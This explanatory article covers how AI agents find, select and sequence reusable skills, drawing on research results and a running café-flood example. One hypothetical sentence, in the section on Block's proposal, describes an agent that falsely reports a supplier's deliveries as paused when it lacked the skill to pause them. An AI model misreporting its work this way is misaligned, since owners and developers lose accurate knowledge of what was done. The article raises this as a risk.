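# How AI agents combine small skills to meet requests nobody planned for

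## What does it mean to compose skills for a request nobody planned for?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next action, acts through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Developers increasingly give agents a library of small, reusable procedures called skills. When no existing procedure covers a request, the agent can compose skills, which means picking several from the library and running them in an order it works out for that request alone. With a modest library, an agent might then handle requests too rare for anyone to have built a procedure for them, but nobody will have reviewed the combined procedure before it runs.

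Suppose a café has flooded. Its owner asks a payments assistant to refund this week's 40 bookings, tell the customers, pause one supplier's deliveries and send the insurer a report of the lost takings. The assistant has six skills: `find_bookings`, `refund`, `message_customer`, `sales_report`, `pause_order` and `email_file`. The payments company has also built two procedures in advance, one for issuing a single refund and one for producing a monthly sales report. The owner could run the refund procedure 40 times by hand, but the other three tasks would remain.

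A tool is a single operation that a model can call, with defined inputs and a defined output. For example, `refund` takes a booking number and an amount and returns a confirmation number. A skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions, code or both, that covers when it applies, what to do and what it returns. A single tool is the simplest case of a skill, but the wider term also covers procedures like `sales_report` that take more than one operation. For that skill, somebody at the payments company has written down which accounts to read, how to treat tips and cancelled orders, and which script turns the totals into a file. The six skills the agent can choose from form its skill library.

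The language model inside the agent produces only text. To call `refund`, it writes the skill's name and inputs. A surrounding program, the harness, then makes the transfer and returns the result to the model. The harness also lists the available skills for the model and enforces permissions, so it could block any refund above a set limit regardless of what the model writes.

The company's two ready-made procedures are fixed workflows, meaning that people or a program set their steps and any branches before the request arrived. For the flood, the agent needs a composed sequence, an ordered set of skill calls that it puts together for one request after the request arrives. It calls `find_bookings`, which returns 40 records, then calls `refund` and `message_customer` once for each record, using that record's details. Then it calls `pause_order` for the supplier, `sales_report` for the takings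 and `email_file` to reach the insurer. The record of these 84 calls, with their inputs and results, is the trace of the run. The agent may have listed the steps before making any calls, or it may have chosen each call after reading the last result, in a loop known as ReAct.

Every operation in that sequence already existed; only the selection, the order and the inputs are new. Some of the order follows from the data. `find_bookings` has to come before `refund` and `message_customer`, which need the booking records, and `sales_report` has to come before `email_file`. Six skills have 720 possible orders, and 120 of them meet those conditions, but some of the 120 are better than others. If the agent tells customers about their refunds before making them, one failed refund leaves a customer with a false message. If `sales_report` subtracts refunds from takings, the insurer will get a different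 figure depending on whether the agent runs the report before or after the refunds, and the agent can't tell this from the skills' names.

The capability union is everything an agent can do with all its available skills, which is usually more than any one request needs. For example, the same six skills would also let the agent email the café's takings to a stranger.

### A formal description of a skill

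Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of research on agent skills, define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). For `sales_report` the parts look like this:

- C, the applicability condition, is a function O × G → {0, 1}. It takes what the agent currently observes (O) and its goal (G), and gives 1 if the skill suits the situation: the owner wants takings for some period, and the café has records for it.
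- π, the policy, is a function O × H → A ∪ Σ. From the observation and the history of the run so far (H) it gives the next thing to do, which is either a basic action from A or another skill from the library Σ. Here: read the transactions, drop the cancelled ones, add up each day, write the file.
- T, the termination condition, is a function O × H × G → {0, 1}. It gives 1 once the skill has finished, successfully or not. The file exists, or a day's records are missing and the skill stops.
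- R, the interface, holds a name, parameters and a return type: `sales_report` takes a start date and an end date and returns a file.

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by removing each in turn. Without C, nothing specifies when to use the skill. Without T, the caller cannot tell when to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without π, the skill has a name but nothing to execute. Since π can pick another skill from Σ, skills can also nest. For example, a `close_for_the_week` skill could call `refund` and `message_customer`.

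Most of this definition predates language models. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. The standard theory had only actions that last one time step. The paper added "options", courses of action that can last many steps, and defined each as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option is available, the policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option ends in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, I contains the states in which a door is present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the option when the door is open. C in the newer definition corresponds to I, and T to β. The interface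 R is new. In the 1999 framework a higher-level policy selects options directly, whereas software has to call a skill by name and pass it inputs.

Sutton and colleagues also defined composition. Given options a and b, the composed option ab runs a until it ends and then b until it ends, but omits b if a ended in a state outside b's initiation set. If `find_bookings` returned an empty list, for example, `refund` would not run. The result is itself an option. Even if a and b each depend only on the current state, ab generally depends on history as well, because the right action differs before and after a has finished. A café agent that has made 17 of its 40 refunds needs the trace, or some other record of which customers it has already refunded, to choose the next call properly.

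In the same framework, an ordinary action counts as an option that lasts exactly one step, which is why a single tool can be treated as the simplest skill. Jiang and colleagues instead keep tools and skills apart, arguing that a tool makes no decisions of its own. They compare the difference to that between a system call and a library routine. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line, with tools determining what an agent can do and skills determining how to do it. The distinction matters little for composition, because the agent has to choose and order both.

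A more important difference from 1999 is how the conditions are defined. In the 1999 version, a state either belongs to an initiation set or does not. *Skill-Pro* (2026) proposes skills whose activation and termination conditions are ordinary English sentences, such as "When the task begins and no prior information or feedback is available." Someone or something has to judge whether such a sentence fits. Jiang and colleagues note that implementations often compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold, so the notation is much more precise than the systems it describes.

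Researchers also haven't settled on one definition of a skill. Zhou and colleagues use three parts (a main instruction document, supporting resources and applicability conditions) and leave the test for completion to the instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) uses six, including the effects a skill should have on the world. That part seems well worth including, because an agent needs to know what `refund` changes to decide whether to run `sales_report` before or after the refunds. The four-part definition covers only what `refund` returns, a confirmation number.

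### How requests are distributed

A long-tail request is of a kind so rare that nobody has built a workflow for it. The name comes from a graph of request types sorted by frequency, where the few common types form tall columns on the left and the many rare ones form a long, low tail on the right.

van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018), in *Robotic Process Automation*, used this graph to explain which office work companies automate. On the left, many cases follow the same structured process, and conventional automation pays for itself. In the middle the work repeats, but too seldom to justify that expense. Here they saw a place for robotic process automation, software that operates the screens of other programs as a clerk would. The right-hand end, with its infrequent and exceptional cases, they left to people. One of their examples is van der Aalst's own move from a Dutch university to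 a German one, which meant changing his health insurance, pension, tax system and bank; such a move, they wrote, often takes several phone calls to get right.

They also put numbers on the graph, writing that 20% of the case types typically account for 80% of the cases and that the other cases take much more time each. They cite no dataset for the split, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

Usage data from AI companies now gives firmer evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts samples of their use into categories of work task. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the least used 80% of task categories made up only 12.7% of use on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and 10.5% among customers who call the models from their own programs. Both shares are below the 20% implied by the 80/20 rule. Yet the most common tasks still make up a minority of use. In the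 January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In business customers' own programs, the top ten made up 32%, up from 28% in the previous edition, according to the full report. On Claude.ai, the top ten's share had fallen to 19% of traffic by February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Suppose a company wanted to serve the Claude.ai traffic with fixed workflows. Ten workflows, one for each of the most common tasks, would cover between a fifth and a quarter of it. Covering 87% would take a workflow for every category in the top fifth, or about 600 if that proportion holds for 3,000 tasks. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different editions. Covering the remaining 13% would take another 2,400 workflows.

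Even this probably understates the tail, because the categories are broad. A heading such as preparing financial reports would cover the café's insurance claim and thousands of requests that have little in common with it. But some of the tail is work that people would hand over if they could. According to the 2025 report, a task may be rare because the model reasons too poorly to do it, or because the firm cannot get the necessary data or approval.

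Other recent sources also point to a long tail of rare requests, though they measure different things. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of the business version of ChatGPT, found that a substantial share of messages fitted none of the main task categories, and interprets this as a long tail. That may be right, but a large "other" category can also mean that the classifier had too few categories. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected prompts that developers had written into software. Question answering appears 14,176 times and system integration 12 times, and four kinds of task make up over 48% of the collection. Since developers had already built software for all of these tasks, the collection probably misses much of the true tail.

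*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.42 million tasks over two weeks on a production platform for general-purpose agents. The median task took two model calls, and the 99th percentile among tasks started by a person was 39. An agent that made the café's 84 skill calls one at a time would far exceed that, but it would need only six or seven model calls if the harness let it request all 40 refunds at once. Recurring automated work is at the opposite extreme from the flood. Jobs with a median gap of half an hour or less between runs accounted for 88.3% of recurring automated tasks, and a fixed workflow is the natural choice for such work.

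However, Zheng and colleagues counted volume, not kinds of request. None of these datasets gives the share of requests to agents for which no workflow existed, which is the number that matters most here.

### Why nobody can write the tail out in advance

A library of n skills allows n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) × (n − 3) ordered sequences of four different skills. The café's six skills give 360 sequences, which a person could read through in an afternoon. A library of 50 skills gives 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 = 5,527,200, and a library of 500 gives about 62 billion. Handling the flood takes six different skills, and a library of 50 allows more than 11 billion sequences of that length.

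These figures alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the sequences are useless, like any that emails a file before creating it. A workflow with branches can also cover many sequences at once, and a far-sighted designer might have built one for a business that has to close suddenly. On the other hand, the count leaves out sequences that repeat a skill, and it ignores inputs, so refunding this week's bookings and refunding last week's count as the same sequence. Cost is the decisive objection to building the workflows in advance, because somebody would have to guess which few thousand of the millions of sequences are worth having, then write, test and maintain each one for requests that may come once in several years or never. Van der Aalst and colleagues gave the same reason for not automating the tail of rare cases.

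Composition avoids that expense only if the rare request consists of common steps. In a later paper, *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining*, van der Aalst uses a constructed log of 100 cases to show how such steps can be hard to see. The log contains seven different sequences of activities, five of which occur only twice each. Each of those five is an ordinary sequence with one unusual activity inserted. Removing the unusual activities leaves only two different sequences. He adds that in large real processes, most cases may follow a path that no other case follows.

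His example also shows a limit of combining skills. Those cases are rare because each contains a rare step. The café's request is a rare combination of everyday steps, such as refunds, messages and reports, so six existing skills are enough for it. If the insurer had required a signed form from a loss adjuster, no combination of the skills in the library could have produced one.

### From planning systems to the Agent Skills standard

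Researchers have been chaining reusable steps by machine since at least the early 1970s. In STRIPS-style planning, each action has explicit preconditions and effects, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Hierarchical task networks use stored methods to break a large task into smaller ones. In the early 2000s, work on web-service composition applied similar planners to online services. All these methods required someone to describe the world in formal symbols first. Language models removed much of that requirement because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, their skills can work from observations and instructions in plain language. Voyager, an early example, is an agent that plays Minecraft using a library of skills it wrote as code.

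Anthropic later developed a common file format, Agent Skills. At its simplest, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which must begin with a name and a description. Anthropic explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts, so that the model has just enough information to tell when each skill is relevant. *Agent Skills (agentskills.io)*, a technical overview on quochuydev's personal website, dates the format's release as an open standard to 18 December 2025.

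Adoption has been fast. In *Skills Night*, Qu (2026) counted over 69,000 skills on 20 February 2026 in skills.sh, a public registry that his company, Vercel, developed. On 22 October 2026 the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a committee from several organisations will oversee it. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that by then people had published over 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, and that more than 70 agent platforms supported the format. Jones is a vice-president of the foundation, and the installation figure comes from Vercel, so both have an interest in large numbers. Installations also don't measure how often agents use the skills, alone or in combination. The figures do show that large libraries exist and that one skill can serve many agents.

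### Block's proposal

Jones describes several companies, including Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, where engineers share hundreds of skills for work such as code review and incident response. Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, has a much more ambitious proposal for its customers. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, he and Roelof Botha want to replace planned products with solutions that software composes for each customer. The essay appeared on 31 March 2026, weeks after Block had laid off about 40% of its staff, as Munis (2026) reported in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*.

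The plan has four components. "Capabilities" are basic financial operations such as payments, lending and payroll, and they serve as the skill library. A "world model" represents the company's operations and uses transaction data to represent each customer. An "intelligence layer" composes capabilities for a particular customer at a particular moment, and "interfaces" such as Cash App deliver the outcome. In the essay's main example, a restaurant's cash flow tightens ahead of a seasonal dip. The intelligence layer combines a short-term loan with a changed repayment schedule and offers both to the owner before the owner has looked for finance. This goes further than the flooded café example, where the owner had asked for something.

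Dorsey and Botha also argue that when the layer cannot compose a solution because a capability is missing, the company learns what to build next. This is an attractive idea. A payments assistant without `pause_order`, for example, would fail on the flood request, and its developers would learn that owners want to pause deliveries. But the method works only when the failure is recognized as one. If the agent instead sent the supplier a message and reported the delivery as paused, the request would count as done, and nobody would learn about the missing skill until the milk arrived.

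The essay reports no results, such as the number of solutions composed, an error rate or a comparison with products that people designed. Dorsey and Botha say that Block is "in the early stages of this transition" and that parts of it will probably break, so the essay is evidence only of what one large company intends. They also reserve certain decisions for people, including ethical questions, high-stakes moments and "novel situations". A request nobody planned for is often a novel situation, but they do not explain how the system would tell which of these requests to hand to a person.

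## How does an agent find the right skills in a large library?

The payments assistant in the café example has only six skills, so its harness can include full instructions for all of them in every prompt. A large company's library may hold hundreds of skills, and public libraries hold hundreds of thousands. Before an agent can combine skills from a library that large, it has to pick out the few that the request needs, including any that the others depend on.

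### Why the whole library can't go in the prompt

Models read text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and developers pay by the token. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* estimates that the tool definitions for a typical setup with five connected services, such as GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work.

Names and short descriptions take far fewer tokens, but they add up too. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), models chose from a list of about 1,000 names and descriptions, which took about 36,000 tokens, or 36 per skill. At that rate, the 700,000 skills on SkillsMP, the largest platform that Zhou and colleagues list, would take about 25 million. The harness also sends the list again with each model call. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills raised the average input for one run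 from 485,000 tokens to 1.95 million.

Long prompts can also make agents worse at their tasks. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested the model MiniMax M2.7 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With 1,000 skills in the library, the agent scored 47.9 when the prompt contained the skills' full text and 72.1 when it contained compressed versions.

Then there is confusion between similar skills. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to name the one skill that fitted a task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results, where n is the number of skills:

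accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

α is the accuracy in a small library (about 0.97), κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72, so the curve gives an accuracy of about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. These values look more like a steady decline than the phase transition Li describes.

Similarity between skills mattered more than library size. When all 20 skills in a library were clearly different, both models chose correctly every time. When Li kept the library at 20 but gave each skill an alternative with a similar description, such as `compute_average` beside `calculate_sum`, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. A payments library with `refund`, `void_payment` and `issue_credit` would have this problem long before it reached 100 skills.

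Sorting the library into groups helped models choose the right skill. With 120 skills, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly about 45% of the time from a flat list, but 83–85% of the time when it first picked a group and then a skill within it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 63% to 72%.

### Staged loading

With staged loading, the model starts from the names and descriptions that the Agent Skills format provides, and opens a skill's full instructions only when it judges the skill relevant. Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* documentation describes how the internet infrastructure company implements this, with three tools that its harness gives the model:

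- `activate_skill` loads a skill's instructions and a list of the files that come with it.
- `read_skill_resource` opens one of those files.
- `run_skill_script` runs a script from the skill's folder, if the developer has allowed scripts.

For the flooded café, the model would see a line describing `sales_report` as a skill that reports takings for a period. It would activate the skill and read its instructions for handling tips and cancelled orders. It might then read a template for the report and run the script that totals each day's takings. The instructions for the other five skills would stay out of the prompt until the model activated those skills.

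This saves a lot of text, but the model now has to decide whether to open a skill based on a sentence or two about it, while also working on the task. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works using SkillsBench, a set of technical tasks that come with the skills they need and programs that check the results. They kept the tasks and the needed skills fixed and added irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. The table gives averages for three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

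| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills that the agent opened | Runs in which it opened no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% |

The agents mostly opened fewer skills, or none, and tried to do the work unaided. They seldom opened a wrong one. Yet when Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same list of over 1,000 skills and asked them only to choose, without doing the task, the models picked out 73.9% of the needed skills. GLM-5 opened 20.9% of the needed skills while working and picked 82.5% when only choosing.

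That is much better than Li's 20% at 200 skills, but the two experiments differ in more than the age of the models. Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random, so few resembled the needed ones, and a model could name up to five. Li's libraries contained many closely similar skills, and the models had to name exactly one. Li's models also couldn't make the most common mistake in Liu's study, which was to choose no skill at all.

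To find out why the agents stopped opening skills, Liu and colleagues took ten tasks and replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the prompt cannot have been the main problem. Telling the agent to consider skills before starting raised the share only to 44.6%. In one of those runs, GLM-5 wrote a plan to load three skills, opened the first and failed the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description works as a conditional instruction (open this if such a situation arises), and that 1,000 of these compete with the task. They present this as an interpretation of the agents' behaviour because they did not look inside the models.

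Developers who check only whether tasks succeed may not notice that an agent is opening fewer of the skills it needs. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 62.2% of a smaller set of 37 tasks in at least one of three attempts, barely less than the 64.9% it solved with none, but the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A strong model can often work out a procedure for itself, but in the café example it cannot deduce the company's rule on tips.

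Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, found the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries. They varied the size from 1 to 30 skills, and most of the drop came between 1 and 10. Again, agents mostly failed by calling no skill, and wrong choices stayed below a few percent. The harness also mattered. In a broader test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and in 65% under OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it in about 97% under both.

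A model that opens skills readily may also open them when it shouldn't. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that touched on a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding unneeded skills on these tasks, so a high opening rate alone doesn't show that a model chooses well.

### Searching before the agent starts

If models choose skills better when they do nothing else at the same time, the harness can make choosing a separate step. It first searches the library and gives the agent a shortlist. The usual method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The harness embeds every skill description once and stores the results. When a request arrives, the harness embeds it and compares that embedding, a, with each stored embedding, b, by their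 cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The skills with the highest scores go on the shortlist.

A second model, called a reranker, can then read the request alongside the candidates and reorder them. Reranking takes longer than the first search, so it runs only on a few dozen skills. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), a keyword search supplied 50 candidates and a language model reranked them. This combination was the strongest method overall in the paper's comparison, ahead of keywords or embeddings alone.

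Long requests make the search harder because only a few of their words bear on any one skill. The flood message, for example, might mention the weather, the insurer, the landlord and an apology to regulars. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test requests, found that ready-made search models struggled with large realistic libraries. Training them on skill retrieval helped, apparently because they learned to focus on the few relevant words. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) instead tries to identify the skills a task will need before the agent acts. This added 21.7 points to one search model's score on one benchmark, but less than a point to another model's score on a different benchmark, so the benefit depends heavily on what the search model already does well.

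Liu and colleagues also measured how a shortlist affects task success. With 1,000 irrelevant skills and ordinary staged loading, the three open-weight models solved 38.6% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When a language model first chose at most five skills, they solved 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. Token use also fell from 1.97 million to 547,000 per run.

At 10,000 skills, giving the full list even to a separate model was no longer feasible. Liu and colleagues compared two alternatives. With embedding search alone, the agent solved 41.5% of tasks. In the other method, a language model wrote several search queries for different parts of the task and chose skills from the pooled results. This raised the share of tasks solved to 50.4%, but preparation took a median of 41 seconds even with only 1,000 irrelevant skills.

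Anthropic offers a search tool that lets the agent find skills itself. Developers mark some tools as deferred, and the model initially sees only the search tool. When it searches, the system loads the full definitions of matching tools, which the model can then call. Anthropic reports that in its internal tests on 2025 models, this cut token use by 85%. Accuracy with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that long tool lists may reduce accuracy less in better models, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that Claude gets significantly worse at selecting tools when there are more than 30 to 50.

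### Finding a set of skills

Search usually scores each skill separately, but a composed sequence needs a set of skills that work together. Suppose the owner types only "refund the bookings". In a library of thousands of skills, `refund` should rank first, and `refund_invoice`, `partial_refund` and `refund_policy` may well come next. The agent also needs `find_bookings`, because `refund` takes a booking number that the owner hasn't given. But the search may not return `find_bookings`, because that skill is about looking up records.

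Small error rates also compound. If a search finds each needed skill 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all six skills for the flood only 53% of the time. Real misses are not quite independent, but searches still find complete sets less often than individual skills. In Liu and colleagues' library with 10,000 irrelevant skills, a single search that returned 100 candidates found 88.2% of the needed skills, but found the complete set for only 78.0% of tasks. Writing several queries raised the share of tasks with a complete set to 86.2%.

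A more direct remedy is to record which skills depend on which. *SkillDAG* (2026) stores these links in a graph, shows the relevant part to the language model and lets the model decide what to do with it. *SkillTrace* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the set of skills in three steps before the agent starts.

1. A language model breaks the request into a tree of smaller requests. Each one at the bottom should turn one input into one output, so that a single skill can handle it. The flood message would give "refund the bookings", "tell the customers" and so on.
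2. The system compares every small request with every skill by embedding similarity. It then assigns one skill to each request so that the total similarity is as high as possible, without using any skill twice.
3. Using a graph that it built in advance, the system adds skills that the assigned ones depend on. The graph links two skills if the output of one sufficiently matches the input of the other.

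The third step uses a version of PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. The system repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

r ← αp + (1 − α)Tᵀr

The vector r holds each skill's relevance score, and p holds the starting scores from step 2, which add up to 1. T holds the strength of the links. With α = 0.2, each round moves 80% of every skill's score along its links to neighbouring skills and returns the other 20% to the skills from step 2.

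For "refund the bookings", step 2 assigns only `refund`, so `refund` gets the whole starting score. Suppose the only links are equally strong ones from `find_bookings` to `refund` and `message_customer`, which both use booking records. The scores settle at 0.44 for `find_bookings`, 0.38 for `refund` and 0.18 for `message_customer`. The system keeps `refund` and adds the other skills with the highest scores, so it includes `find_bookings` even if that skill's description matches the request poorly.

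If the system adds two skills, `message_customer` is included too, though the owner asked only for refunds, because relevance spreads along links in both directions, to skills that supply an input and to skills that use an output. The rule against using a skill twice could also cause problems. If the first step produced separate requests to refund bookings and to refund deposits, the system could match only one of them to `refund` and would give the other the next best match.

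Yao and colleagues compared SkillTrace with four alternatives, using GPT-5.6 throughout. The SkillsBench library had 200 skills and the ALFWorld library had 37. One alternative, Graph-of-Skills, also spreads relevance along links but does not break up the request first.

| Method | SkillsBench tasks solved, of 87 | SkillsBench success rate as reported | ALFWorld success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library in the prompt | 29 | 36.69% | 90.00% |
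| Embedding search | 36 | 42.12% | 87.86% |
| SkillDAG | 35 | 41.38% | 90.00% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 39 | 46.49% | 86.43% |
| SkillTrace | 44 | 53.17% | 91.43% |

SkillTrace came first on both SkillsBench and ALFWorld, but the SkillsBench percentages don't match the task counts. SkillTrace solved 44 of 87 tasks, which is 50.6%, not the reported 53.17%, and the other methods' percentages are also too high. By the counts, SkillTrace solved five more tasks than Graph-of-Skills, but each method attempted each task only once, so luck could account for some of the lead. On ALFWorld, where the library has only 37 skills and needs little searching, SkillTrace completed 128 of 140 episodes, two more than an agent with the whole library in its prompt.

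Removing the links between skills lowered SkillTrace's reported SkillsBench rate to 40.22%, slightly below plain embedding search. So breaking up the request did little good unless the system also followed the dependencies between skills. Better search also couldn't make up for a weaker model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, SkillTrace reached only 16.00%, less than a percentage point above Graph-of-Skills.

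### What a description can't tell the agent

Most of these methods rely heavily on the text written about each skill, and some of that text is poor. When Han and colleagues put the full instructions in the prompt from the start, the skills that gained most had abstract names, such as `tdd` and `structured-autonomy-plan`. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compared search over names and descriptions with search over the full instructions, and used the full instructions in its later experiments. Li recommends more specific descriptions, such as "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data".

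An agent can't judge how well a skill works from a description of what it does, even if the description is accurate. Two skills for refunding card payments might have identical descriptions, but one of them fails whenever a customer has paid in two instalments. A search of those descriptions wouldn't rank the working skill higher.

*Automated Composition of Agents* (Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing components as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Each component has a cost, and the aim is the highest chance of success within a budget. Unlike in the classic puzzle, nobody knows an item's value in advance, so the method tests components before choosing them.

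A language model first lists the abilities a task needs and writes test questions for each. For web research, one question was to find the current population of Tokyo. The system finds candidate components by embedding search and runs them on the questions in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm). A model then marks each answer right or wrong. The system accepts a component if its score per dollar exceeds a threshold that depends on how much of the budget is already spent, then moves on to the next ability.

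With 120 tools, this improved success rates by up to 31.6% over search by description. When the system chose a team from over 100 specialised agents, the success rate rose from 37% to 87%. All of these results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, so current models may not show gains of the same size.

This method has a bigger problem with rare requests. Yuan and colleagues chose one set of components for a whole kind of task and kept it fixed, so the same testing served many requests. The café owner will probably send the flood message once, and won't want to wait while the assistant tries out different refund skills. It would make more sense to test each skill when it is added to the library and store the score beside its description. Testing `refund` would require a dummy account to avoid moving real money. Testing skills one at a time could also miss errors that arise when they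 are combined. For example, `sales_report` could pass every test and still give the insurer the wrong figure if the agent ran it after the refunds.

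## How does an agent put skills into a working sequence?

Once the search has given the payments assistant exactly the six skills that the flood request needs, the assistant still has to make 84 calls with them (40 refunds, 40 messages and four others) in an order that works, and carry the right details from each call to the next. It can choose each call after reading the previous result, write out a plan before it starts, or write a program that makes the calls. These methods differ mainly in how much the agent does before it looks at the results.

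### Choosing each call after the last result

In ReAct, the step-by-step loop, the model writes brief reasoning, makes a call, reads the result and decides what to do next. For the flood request, it might call `find_bookings`, read the 40 records, refund the first one, read the confirmation number and move on to the second. At one call per turn, this takes 84 turns.

On every turn, the model's input includes the request, the skill descriptions and all earlier calls with their results, so it can change its plan at any point. If the eighteenth refund fails because a card has expired, the model reads the error before its next step and can hold back that customer's message. It may also find details that nobody told it to check, such as a note on one booking that the owner has already repaid the customer in cash.

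The price is a lot of repeated reading. If the starting prompt has B tokens and each call adds t tokens with its result, then n turns take this many input tokens:

nB + t × n(n − 1)/2

With a prompt of 3,000 tokens and another 150 tokens per call, the model processes about 775,000 tokens over the 84 turns, although the complete record at the end is under 16,000 tokens long. Many providers charge less for text their systems have recently processed, but the owner still has to wait for 84 replies.

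*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the loop is short-sighted and can get stuck repeating itself. Short-sightedness matters for the café because the refunds may change the figures in `sales_report`. A model that plans one call at a time may make all 40 refunds before it takes the report into account.

A harness can shorten the loop by accepting several calls in one turn, so the model can make all 40 refund calls together. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tests with up to 70 independent calls, but in only 75% of tests with 72 calls and in none with 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 without trouble. Batching also loses part of the loop's advantage, because the model commits to all 40 refunds before it sees whether the first one worked.

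### Writing the plan first

The model can instead write the whole sequence in one go and leave the running to other software. For the flood, the plan might be:

1. Run `sales_report` for the week.
2. Run `find_bookings` for the week.
3. For each booking, run `refund` and then `message_customer`.
4. Run `pause_order` for the supplier.
5. Run `email_file` to send the report to the insurer.

The model writes this plan from the request and the skill descriptions, before it has any results. It can't list all 84 calls because it doesn't have the booking numbers, so something else has to turn step 3 into 80 calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes several options. Ordinary code can work through the steps, a small language model can fill in the inputs for each call, or a ReAct agent can take on one step as its whole task. With ordinary code, the plan takes a single model call,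 and independent steps can run at the same time.

The model can correct the plan only when something, usually an error, prompts it to revisit it. It then gets the results so far and rewrites the remaining steps. A declined card could trigger this, but refunding the customer whom the owner had already repaid in cash would not, because `refund` would return a confirmation number as usual.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows formally that an agent planning as it acts can match or exceed the success rate of planning in advance with the same model. The agent can at least match that rate because the model can write a plan on its first turn and then follow it. In practice, agents that plan as they act don't always do this well, and planning in advance can also be much cheaper to run.

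*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) compared several agent designs. The success rate of an agent with a fixed plan dropped to nearly zero in scenes that violated the assumptions of classical planning, such as those where the agent could not observe everything or could not undo an action. The ReAct agent did better in moderately difficult scenes, but it used much more time and many more tokens as the scenes grew more complex. The fixed-plan agent sometimes used less time and fewer tokens than the ReAct agent, mostly because it abandoned the task sooner.

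Many systems therefore combine the methods by writing a rough plan and using the loop to carry out each step. *Prefix Executability* (2026) measured how much the loop contributes in such a system. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, attempted 200 tasks with a plan it could depart from. It completed 148, but 138 of those runs included at least one invalid step. If each run had ended at its first invalid step, only 10 would have succeeded.

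In one of these runs, the agent tried to remove a contact, got a rejection, looked up the contact's identifier and tried again. The rejected call did no harm, but a refund of the wrong amount goes through, and trying again doesn't bring the money back. The 138 recoveries are good evidence for checking results along the way, but they don't show that an agent can recover from mistakes that change something.

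### Writing a program

A program can express the same sequence with loops and conditions:

```python
report = sales_report(monday, sunday)
bookings = find_bookings(monday, sunday)
failed = []

for b in bookings:
    confirmation = refund(b["number"], b["amount"])
    if confirmation:
        message_customer(b["customer"], "We have refunded your booking.")
    else:
        failed.append(b["number"])

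pause_order(supplier)
email_file(report, insurer)
print(len(bookings), "bookings; failed refunds:", failed)
```

The harness runs the program, and the model reads only what the last line prints, so the 40 booking records and the 80 results from refunds and messages never enter the prompt. If all goes well, the request takes two model calls, one to write the program and one to read its output and reply to the owner.

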